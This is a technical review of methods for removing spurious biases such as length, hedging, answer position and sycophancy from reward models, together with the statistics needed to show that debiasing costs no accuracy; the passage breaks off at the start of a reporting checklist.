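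*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds two kinds of answer pairs to the training data. For the first kind, a language model lists the properties that a good answer to the prompt should have, then rewrites answers to make one of those properties better or worse. Pairs of the second kind differ mainly in spurious features and are labeled as ties. Average RewardBench accuracy rose by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in one section rose by up to 13.2%. The content rewrites give the reward model new information about quality, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the ties on accuracy.

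### Adding ties

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of where the weight on a spurious feature comes from. The theory covers policies trained with DPO whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of core features, which determine the better answer, and spurious features, which do not. Since DPO applies the logistic loss to reward differences, the same reasoning applies to a reward model that is linear in its features.

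In the theory, spurious weight has two sources. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias, arises when chosen answers are longer on average, so the first training step already raises the weight on length. The second, leakage, arises when length varies together with a core feature such as completeness. Length then acquires a weight even if chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average. Balancing removes the mean bias but not the leakage, which is why the balanced model in the Gaussian example ended up with a negative weight on length instead of zero.

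Both sources are properties of the data distribution, so more pairs of the same kind do not help. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, add that the problem persists even if no pair is mislabelled. However, if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and depended only on core features that the model could read, the best fit to unlimited data would put no weight on length. Labels without mistakes do not follow that formula, because it gives the worse answer some chance of being chosen.

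Tie training adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and labels one of them as the winner at random. If the model scores one answer higher by m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where σ is the logistic function. This is smallest at m = 0, when the two scores are equal. The core features are the same in both answers, so the tie acts directly only on the spurious weights. As *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains, random labels leave the mean bias of the ordinary pairs in place and add resistance to it. In a simplified case with small weights, where length is the only feature and varies as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, one tie per ordinary pair halves the weight on length. Nine ties per pair reduce it to a tenth.

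The proof relies on a stability assumption and on the features being spurious. If a feature is partly informative, ties can still lower accuracy. In the Gaussian example, a large number of ties would produce the score that ignores length, which is 0.8 points less accurate than the best score. Balancing, which pushes the weight on length below zero, lowers accuracy by about twice as much.

Training on ties also requires a reliable judgement that two answers are equally good. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post raised the case of a developer who can only check whether answers look good after careful inspection. In that case, ties can reduce the weight on features that impress a hasty reader, but not on features that also fool a careful one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary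 DPO made policies worse at translation and summarisation, while versions of DPO with a separate probability for ties avoided this. The result points to a risk, but the experiments were not designed to remove a spurious feature, so they do not measure how much performance would be lost by using ties for that purpose.

Careful selection can reduce the number of ties needed. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie's effect on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. A tie with no gap has no effect, and one with a gap of 2.0 has almost eight times the effect of one with a gap of 0.2. Choosing the ties with the largest gaps requires no list of spurious features. In the paper's experiments, it reduced spurious reliance about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. The experiments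 measured success by spurious reliance, so they don't show how this selection affects accuracy on a preference benchmark.

### Turning benchmark losses into training weights

Wang and colleagues' method, patterning, keeps the existing pairs but changes how much each one counts in training. They first trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then sampled 400 slightly different versions of it by continuing training with random noise and a pull back towards the original weights. For each version, they measured the loss on individual training pairs and on each split of RM-Bench.

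These measurements show which training pairs affect which split. If versions that fit a certain pair better also tend to do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The susceptibility of split i to pair j expresses this as a covariance across the sampled versions:

χ_ij = −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss).

A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on the split. The developer then chooses a target, dμ, which lists the desired change in each loss. For Easy, Normal and Hard, Wang and colleagues used (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on the other two. The weight of pair j is

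ρ_j = 1 + α (χ⁺dμ)_j,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix. It finds the smallest change in weights that should produce the requested shift, and α sets the strength. With α = 250, a pair whose entry in χ⁺dμ is 0.002 gets a weight of 1.5. An entry of −0.006 gives a weight of −0.5, in which case Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected answers and use a weight of 0.5. They swapped 5.3% of the pairs in this way, then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

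A second target treated five kinds of prompt separately (chat, code, maths, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful), which gave fifteen losses instead of three. For each kind, the aim was to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss and leave the Normal loss unchanged. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a reward model trained on the unweighted data. Every row except the last is an average over five training runs.

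| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Three losses, weaker target | −6.8 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −4.9 | −9.4 |

The three-loss version cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. By the break-even formula, its overall accuracy would not change on a test set with about 50% bias-aligned pairs, compared with 65% for the fifteen-loss version. Many ordinary preference datasets fall between these two figures, so the three-loss version would probably lose accuracy on them and the fifteen-loss version might gain.

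Length explains only part of what patterning does. Patterning's weights had a correlation of −0.23 with how many more words the chosen answer had than the rejected one. When Wang and colleagues set weights from length alone, scaled to match patterning's, the model overcorrected and was 26 points more accurate on Hard than on Easy. They had not tuned this comparison, so a milder length rule might do better. Formatting mattered little, because its correlation with the weights almost disappeared among pairs of similar length.

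The RM-Bench results are biased upward because its labels determined the training weights. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, though Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the targets and strengths.

### Tracing a loss to 2,112 training pairs

The three-loss version's results varied widely by type of prompt. On chat prompts, Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, so the model became almost neutral on style. Normal accuracy rose by 1.1 points. On harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points and Normal accuracy by 16.8.

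The preferred answer to such a request is a full reply, and the rejected one is usually a short refusal. Wang and colleagues therefore searched the training data for similar pairs and found 2,112 in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The weight was negative for 27% of them, so the retrained model learned to prefer the refusal in those pairs.

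Length accounted for about 60% of the reduction, since other pairs with equally uneven lengths had an average weight of 0.56. The rest was specific to refusals.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained the model. On the affected prompts, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points on Easy and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal. Across RM-Bench, the change in Normal accuracy went from −1.5 to +0.1 points, while Hard accuracy still rose by 14.6 points. Less than 3% of the training data had therefore caused the entire measured loss on matched pairs. The loss came from treating helpful replies as if they had won only because they were long, and a developer could fix it without bringing back the style bias.

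The loss on RewardBench 2 was still 1.4 points after this repair, so it had a different cause. It also did not depend only on how much bias the reweighting removed. Wang and colleagues reused the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, where they had much less effect on style. The fifteen-loss weights raised that model's Hard accuracy by only 1.9 points and lowered its RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.8, while the three-loss weights raised Hard accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 0.6. One likely reason is that the fifteen-loss target reversed the labels of 18.1% of the training pairs, more than three times as many as the three-loss target, and many of the original labels may have been right.

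## Are some biases harder to remove without loss?

The accuracy loss may also depend on which bias a developer removes. Fein and colleagues looked for five biases in five reward models and asked which ones a simple linear correction could remove. They classified biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position as removable this way, but not agreement with the user or a preference for particular language models' writing styles.

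Three of the reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and use Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B as base models. The fourth comes from AllenAI, which developed RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, based on the small language model DeBERTa.

### Projecting out a direction

The method starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one with the feature and one without. For each answer, the researchers record h, the activations in the final layer at the end of the answer, from which the reward head computes the score. They average h over the answers with the feature (h⁺) and over those without it (h⁻), and scale the difference to length 1:

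p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖.

To correct a new answer, they remove the part of its activations that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − α (p·h) p.

At α = 1, the setting for almost all of the experiments, nothing along p remains. The method corrects several biases at once by making their directions perpendicular to each other and subtracting each one.

If the reward head is a weighted sum with weights w, the correction lowers the score by α(w·p)(p·h). Suppose w·p is 0.5 and padding raises an answer's p·h by 2. The padding then adds 1 point to the score through the direction p, and the correction removes that point when α = 1. In a reward model that penalises padding, w·p is negative and the same formula restores the lost points. A fixed length penalty cannot do this because it always favours shorter answers.

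At full strength, the correction gives the two groups of answers that defined p the same average score, because their average activations differed only along p. The corrected model is therefore neutral on average by the rewriting measure, as long as the two groups differ only in the feature.

### Length, and models that now penalise it

To test length bias, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one wrong solution. The same model then wrote a much longer version of the correct solution. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the longer correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after the correction.

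| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar length bias. Its accuracy fell 37 points on the verbose solutions, but it was already near chance when the lengths were similar, so it had little ability to judge the solutions to begin with.

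The four recent models have the opposite bias. AllenAI's model was 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues link this to training on data curated to eliminate the preference for verbosity, and the curation seems to have overcorrected. If some of the long rewrites introduced mistakes, part of the penalty was justified.

In these models, the correction raised accuracy on verbose solutions by 2 to 19 points and changed accuracy on concise ones by at most 0.7 points. The concise pairs are nearly matched in length, so this is good evidence that the correction didn't harm the models' judgement of maths. The effect on total accuracy is still unknown, because the test has no pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

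On RewardBench 2, the same four models' scores correlated positively with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A developer who checked only this correlation would have concluded that the models favoured long answers, and would have penalised length further. Both results can be right, because RewardBench 2 covers other subjects and the correlation pools answers to different prompts.

Fein and colleagues also compared their projection method with Huang and colleagues' regression in best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval prompts, the regression cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the regression increased the correlation from 0.10 to 0.12, and projection reduced it to 0.04. On GSM8K, the regression lowered the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 61.2%, and projection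 raised it to 62.8%. Projection's gain came entirely from DeBERTa, since no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, projection improved the length-controlled win rate for four models, but answers selected with AllenAI's corrected model won 46% of comparisons against those selected with the original.

### Hedged answers, stated confidence and answer position

Fein and colleagues tested for a bias against uncertainty by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. They used multiple-choice questions from four test sets on maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

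Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and by 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After the correction, the average penalty was close to zero, and no model's penalty exceeded 1.8 points.

The correction also made the models' response to hedging more informative about whether they had ranked the question correctly. Before the correction, the four recent models, averaged over the test sets, preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 97% of cases when they ranked the question correctly and in 88% when they did not. Afterwards, the figures were 67% and 40%. But this meant that the models preferred the hedged version in a third of the cases they ranked correctly, where the researchers' own ranking puts the direct version first.

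A related test shows that full projection can remove too much. Fein and colleagues appended a confidence rating of low, medium or high to each correct answer and measured how well the rating a reward model scored highest correlated with its accuracy on the question. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength projection left it unchanged. Stated confidence was evidently a partly informative feature in the second model, and full projection discarded that information.

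Position bias is less clearly one of the biases that can be removed. The researchers moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. For DeBERTa, the standard deviation across positions, averaged over the test sets, fell from 22 points to 6. For the four recent models together, it fell only from 7.0 to 6.3, and Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve. However, that model's bias toward the first option shrank when the options appeared in running text.

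### The effect on RewardBench 2

The paper reports that average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. However, averaging its results for individual models gives 69.8% for the hedging correction.

| Reward model | Before | Length | Position | Hedging | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.6 |
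| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 77.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrections do not significantly degrade accuracy, meaning that any loss is reliably smaller than 5 points. DeBERTa provides no evidence for this, because its accuracy before correction was already close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the other four models, removing sensitivity to hedging barely lowered accuracy.

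Correcting for length lowered the AllenAI model's score by 1.9 points, the largest loss from a single correction among those four models. That is about 0.75 points of pairwise accuracy if the three comparisons in each item are independent. AllenAI's model also had the strongest penalty on verbosity, but the size of the bias does not explain the loss by itself. The same correction closed most of Skywork-Qwen-8B's 14-point gap between concise and verbose solutions without any loss.

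Accuracy also does not measure changes in the size of the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, with almost no change in the rankings. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies, because training depends on the size of the scores.

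### Agreement with the user

For sycophancy, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X" to the question. They first looked only at questions where the reward model had ranked the answers correctly without the suggestion, so the user's suggestion was not needed to rank them correctly.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
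| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The shortfall in the second column is odd for a sycophantic model. Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked the answers to all of these questions correctly before the opinion was added, yet it got 11% of them wrong when the user endorsed the right answer. Adding any opinion to the prompt seems to change some rankings, so some errors in the first column may not come from deference to the user.

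Fein and colleagues then projected out a direction that separates answers agreeing with the suggestion from answers disagreeing with it. Averaged over models and test sets, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 44% to 38%. For AllenAI's model on maths questions, it rose from 76% to 89%. On questions a reward model had got wrong without a suggestion, right suggestions led it to the correct answer 27% of the time after the projection, down from 51%.

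The first result is a failure of the method, but the second is harder to avoid. If a reward model gets a question wrong by itself, it will still get it wrong when it completely ignores the user, so any method that removes its response to suggestions also removes the help it gets from correct ones. The user's opinion is partly informative, and whether to use it depends on how often users are right. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of questions correctly by itself, users are equally reliable on all questions, and the correction does no other harm. With the average changes above, the correction would raise accuracy only if users were right less than about 48% of the time.

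Fein and colleagues give no RewardBench 2 result for the sycophancy correction, so its effect on benchmark accuracy is unknown. Part of any measured loss could come from biased labels, as with length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how annotators who reward answers that match the user's premise can lead a reward model to favour agreement over correctness.

### Familiar writing styles

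The fifth bias concerns answers that resemble the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured the probability a language model assigns to an answer, per byte of text, relative to the median for nine other language models. They correlated this measure with the reward for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts.

The correlation averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value for each reward model, but it was larger for some individual language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned relatively high probability, with correlations from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a correlation of −0.21 with the style of Llama 2 7B.

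These correlations may partly reflect quality. If a stronger language model assigns higher probability to good answers than weaker ones do, a reward model that scored only quality would also appear to favour the stronger model's style. Rewriting the same content in different models' styles would separate the effect of style from that of quality. Fein and colleagues did not report accuracy after removing a style direction, so their claim that this bias resists linear correction is based on a separate test of the activations.

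### An earlier sycophancy probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had more success with a linear method. They trained a classifier on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic answers and subtracted its output S from the reward R:

R_new = R − λS.

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward between answers to the same prompt.

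A classifier trained only on matters of opinion would penalise every kind of agreement, so the training data also included film reviews about which the user made a right or wrong claim. Agreement with these claims counted as sycophantic only when the claim was wrong. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples using activations from layer 16, and a single-layer classifier generalised better than deeper ones.

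Papadatos and Freedman tested the new reward by having a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. With the original reward model, UltraRM, best-of-N selection made the comments depend more on the user's opinion as N grew, but with the penalty, they depended on it less. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced this dependence without any correction, and the penalty reduced it further. A fixed λ, unlike projection, applies the same kind of deduction whether or not the reward model already favours sycophancy.

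*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward model that adds up ratings for named behaviours. Increasing the model's penalty for sycophancy substantially reduced the effect of whether users said they liked the text.

Neither result contradicts the failure that Fein and colleagues found. Feedback on a poem has no correct tone, so making the tone depend less on the user cannot make a right answer wrong. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure accuracy on a preference benchmark, and left the trade-off between control and performance to future work. DIR's flattery test was easier in another way, because it planted one fixed phrase.

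### Is the bias hard to remove, or is the method too simple?

Fein and colleagues support their classification by testing how many directions hold each bias. They trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate two groups of answers, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. If one direction holds the bias, the second classifier should perform near chance (an AUC of 0.5). The table shows the range over the five reward models.

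| Groups to separate | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a right suggestion | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The results for style and position are similar, although the paper classes style as the more complex bias. For both, the first classifier had moderate to good success, and the second could detect little after one direction was removed. These results only weakly support the paper's distinction.

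Unlike the other classifiers in the table, the sycophancy classifier has to detect whether the claim an answer agrees with is true. The length classifier, for example, only has to detect length. The sycophancy classifier's poor performance suggests that the final layer holds no simple, general signal for misplaced agreement, though other layers might.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found such a signal in ordinary language models. They used the same kind of mean difference, but built separate directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones, on questions the model could answer. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity 0.99), nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07), and partly realigned from layer 30. Adding the direction for false claims changed sycophantic agreement by 17 points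 on average across layers, while the largest change in genuine agreement or praise averaged 1 point.

Fein and colleagues contrasted agreement with disagreement at the final layer, which may be an unfavourable combination. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested the same contrast at an early layer of Llama 3 8B. On some topics, the model sycophantically agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering along the resulting direction cut agreement on these topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different regions, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both.

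Where the correction is applied may also matter. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) traces the sycophancy signal to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, and reports that steering is effective there. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), penalizing the use of a sycophancy concept during DPO reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters while preserving general capabilities.

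All of this evidence comes from language models that write answers, and a reward model may represent agreement differently. Still, the evidence makes "resistant to linear removal" too strong a description of sycophancy. Fein and colleagues show only that sycophancy resists one linear correction, applied to the final layer with one choice of contrast.

### What a non-linear method would have to show

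Non-linear methods already exist for concept erasure, the task of making an attribute impossible to recover from a model's activations. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, transform the activations in small steps and measure accuracy on the main task after each one. When they removed gender from representations of short biographies, with profession labels available during erasure, the loss in accuracy at predicting profession was mild for DeepSeek's representations and larger for those of BERT, an older model. They infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world. For a reward model, measuring accuracy on matched pairs at each strength of correction would be more informative than one score before correction and one after.

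Erasure may still be the wrong goal for sycophancy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves an upper limit on how much information can remain after a concept is completely erased, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that strong erasure often requires removing a large part of the representation. If users are usually right, answers that agree with them are more often correct. Erasing all trace of agreement from the activations would then also remove some information about correctness, just as forcing scores to be independent of length did in the Gaussian example.

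*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) separately scores how much information tied to the erased concept is removed and how much independent information is preserved. A comparable test for sycophancy would start with questions whose answers the reward model ranks correctly without a user's suggestion. On these questions, removing the bias should reduce agreement with wrong suggestions but not with right ones. Accuracy should also not fall on prompts that contain no opinion. The test should separately count right answers that the model reached only by following the user, because losing them is an expected result of ignoring the user, not a sign of damage.

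The non-linear method would also need to beat a linear one that had the same training examples and choice of layers. Otherwise its advantage might come from training examples that better contrast misplaced with justified agreement, which a linear method could use too.

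## When does a study show that no accuracy was lost?

Many of the corrections described so far changed benchmark accuracy by less than 2 points. On a benchmark with one or two thousand items, chance alone can produce differences of that size. A study that finds no significant drop may therefore have had too little data to detect one.

In an ordinary significance test, researchers call a drop in accuracy significant if chance would rarely produce one that large when the correction has no effect. Suppose a correction actually lowers accuracy by 2 points, and researchers test it on 200 pairs. If the original and corrected models differ in correctness on 10% of the pairs, the measured change has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the test will miss the loss about 85% of the time.

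If these researchers measured a drop of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 3.9. They could truthfully report no significant drop, but their data would be compatible with a loss of 4 points.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the correction does cause a serious loss. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest loss that would matter, and assumes that the true loss is at least that large. With D for accuracy after the correction minus accuracy before it, and SE for the standard error of D, the test statistic is

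t = (D + δ) / SE.

On a large benchmark, a value above 1.645 is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the assumption that the loss is at least δ. The loss is then probably smaller than δ, though it may not be zero. If the value is lower, the data cannot rule out a loss of δ.

A drop in accuracy can be statistically significant and still pass this test. The three-loss version of patterning changed accuracy on RewardBench 2 by −1.4 points, and Wang and colleagues give a standard error of 0.4 over five training runs. The 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to −0.3, which excludes zero, so the drop is significant. But the whole interval is well above −5, so the method would count as non-inferior with a 5-point margin.

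The margin therefore determines what the test can establish, and researchers should set it before they see the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for equivalence tests, the two-sided version in which a large gain also counts as a difference. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check the procedure for false alarms.

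### Is a 5-point margin tight enough?

Fein and colleagues used a margin of 5 points on RewardBench 2, chosen to match the spread among the top reward models on the leaderboard. In Malik and colleagues' published results, the top five scored 84.1, 82.1, 80.5, 80.0 and 79.5. A correction could therefore lower the best model's score to that of the fifth, and the loss of 4.6 points would still be within the margin.

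A 5-point loss is therefore too large to allow when claiming that debiasing doesn't lower accuracy. Developers use differences of this size to choose between reward models, so an acceptable loss should be a fraction of the spread between models. In RewardBench 2's four-answer format, a 5-point loss for a model that scores 80% corresponds to only about 2 points of pairwise accuracy if the three comparisons are independent, but most of the disputed losses are no larger than that.

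Fein and colleagues list scores and significance levels for each model, which allow a rough estimate of the missing confidence intervals. Their length correction lowered the AllenAI model's score by 1.9 points, and the result passed the non-inferiority test at the 1% level but not at the 0.1% level. This implies a standard error of roughly 1.0 to 1.3 points and a 95% interval for the loss of about 0 to 4 points. The correction would have failed the test with a 2-point margin, and with a 1-point margin and the same standard error it would have failed even if the score had not changed.

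### How small a loss can one benchmark detect?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for two models tested on the same n items. The researcher takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item, then divides the variance of these differences by n and takes the square root. When each item is simply right or wrong, the difference is 0 wherever the models agree and +1 or −1 wherever they disagree. If they disagree on a share q of the items, and the change in accuracy is small,

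SE ≈ √(q / n).

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items across its six domains. Fein and colleagues list 2,985 in their table of datasets, but that is the size of the original RewardBench. The table shows the accuracy losses that a test of this size can detect if every item counts equally. The last column gives the true loss that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Items on which the models disagree | Standard error | 95% interval | Detectable loss |
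|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.33 points | ±0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.52 points | ±1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.73 points | ±1.4 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.04 points | ±2.0 | 2.9 |

At 10% disagreement, one run can reliably detect a loss of about 2 points but not a loss of 1 point. Without pairing the results by item, the standard error of the difference between two models near 80% accuracy would be 1.3 points, because the calculation would treat them as if they had answered different questions.

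The 10% disagreement rate is an assumption. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. At 80% accuracy, that means the two models disagree on about 16% of items. A lightly corrected reward model should agree with its original more often than two separate language models do, but a strongly corrected one may not. The regression-based length correction must have changed at least 20% of FsfairX's verdicts on RM-Bench, because accuracy fell by 29 points on Easy and rose by 30 on Hard. Tests of strong corrections tell us the most about how much accuracy debiasing loses, but they need the largest benchmarks.

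Estimates from RewardBench 2 are less precise than the table suggests because the official score gives its six domains equal weight, so noise in the small domains counts for more. At 10% disagreement in every domain, this raises the standard error from 0.73 to 0.88 points, as if the benchmark had only about 1,290 items. The precise instruction following domain has 160 items, so a test could reliably detect a loss there only if it were at least 7 points.

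Items may also be related. RM-Bench builds nine comparisons from each prompt, and a reward model that misjudges the content in one of them will often misjudge it in the others. Miller recommends using a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. RM-Bench's Normal split has three pairs for each of 1,327 prompts, or 3,981 in total. If 10% of the verdicts change, the standard error is 0.50 points when the pairs are independent and 0.87 when the three verdicts on a prompt always change together. Many of the Normal losses reported for individual models are 1 to 1.6 points, and are therefore near or below the smallest loss the split can detect.

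### Why retrained models need several seeds

When a developer corrects a reward model without retraining it, chance variation in its measured accuracy comes mainly from the choice of benchmark items, because the finished model gives the same answer the same score every time. Retraining adds variation from the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training pairs, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce models with different accuracies.

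Wang and colleagues trained their uncorrected model with five seeds, and its RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. At that level of variation, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 1 point over a third of the time. Debiasing can also increase the variation between seeds. On RM-Bench's Easy split, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for the uncorrected model and 3.0 for the three-loss version. Researchers who ran each model only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the method.

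Sida Wang points out that repeated runs on one benchmark cannot show how much the result depends on its particular questions. The 0.4-point standard error for patterning covers only the variation between seeds. If the choice of items contributed a standard error of 0.7 points, the combined standard error would be about 0.8, and the 95% interval around the 1.4-point loss would include zero. The loss is clear on these 1,865 items but less certain on a new set of similar ones.

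### Tuning on the test benchmark

Even a precise measurement can miss a loss if the researchers chose their settings using the same benchmark. Each combination's score is partly luck, so the best score tends to be too high. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, tuned CIRM on 500 RewardBench items, trying 100 of 16,807 combinations of settings. If all 100 were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1 point, the best would look about 2.5 points better than it really was. In practice the scores are correlated, which reduces the effect.

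Shinoda and colleagues tuned their settings on 500 RewardBench items and reported results on the rest, so those results don't benefit from settings that happened to fit the 500 items by chance. But the remaining items come from the same sources and have the same mix of aligned and conflicting pairs, so settings that suit the mix in the 500 items will suit the others as well. Their results on RM-Bench, which they didn't use for tuning, are better evidence.

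Patterning's fifteen-loss version gained 1.7 points on RM-Bench, the source of its training weights, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2, which was not fully held out either. A reader who saw only the RM-Bench result would conclude that debiasing had raised accuracy. Fein and colleagues kept construction and testing further apart for their length correction. They built it from maths problems and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

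Researchers also have to keep test items out of the training data. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared a prompt or a run of 13 words with their test benchmarks, which reduced the data from 77,004 pairs to 66,850. However, their method used the benchmark answers, without the labels, to decide which attributes to correct.

### Reporting only conflicting pairs, or only an average

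BiasReducer's main results all come from tests made only of bias-conflicting pairs, and such tests leave out the accuracy usually lost to debiasing. Liu and colleagues could have measured that loss precisely on the 13,172 ordinary pairs they used to enforce their 2-point limit, where 10% disagreement gives a standard error of only 0.3 points. Reporting the actual change on those pairs, with its interval of about ±0.5 points, would have been far more informative than reporting the limit.

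An average can hide a loss even when the benchmark contains every kind of pair. Fein and colleagues give one RewardBench 2 score per model for each correction, and these scores seem to count every item equally. Weighting Malik and colleagues' domain scores for Skywork-Llama-8B by the number of items gives about 89%, which is close to the 89.4% that Fein and colleagues report. The official score is 84.1%. With this weighting, a correction that lowered accuracy on precise instruction following by 10 points would lower the total by only 0.9 points. A test of the total would probably miss that loss, but a separate test of the 160 precise instruction following items would probably detect it.

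### What to look for in a claim of no loss

A study that claims to have removed a bias without losing accuracy should report at least the following:

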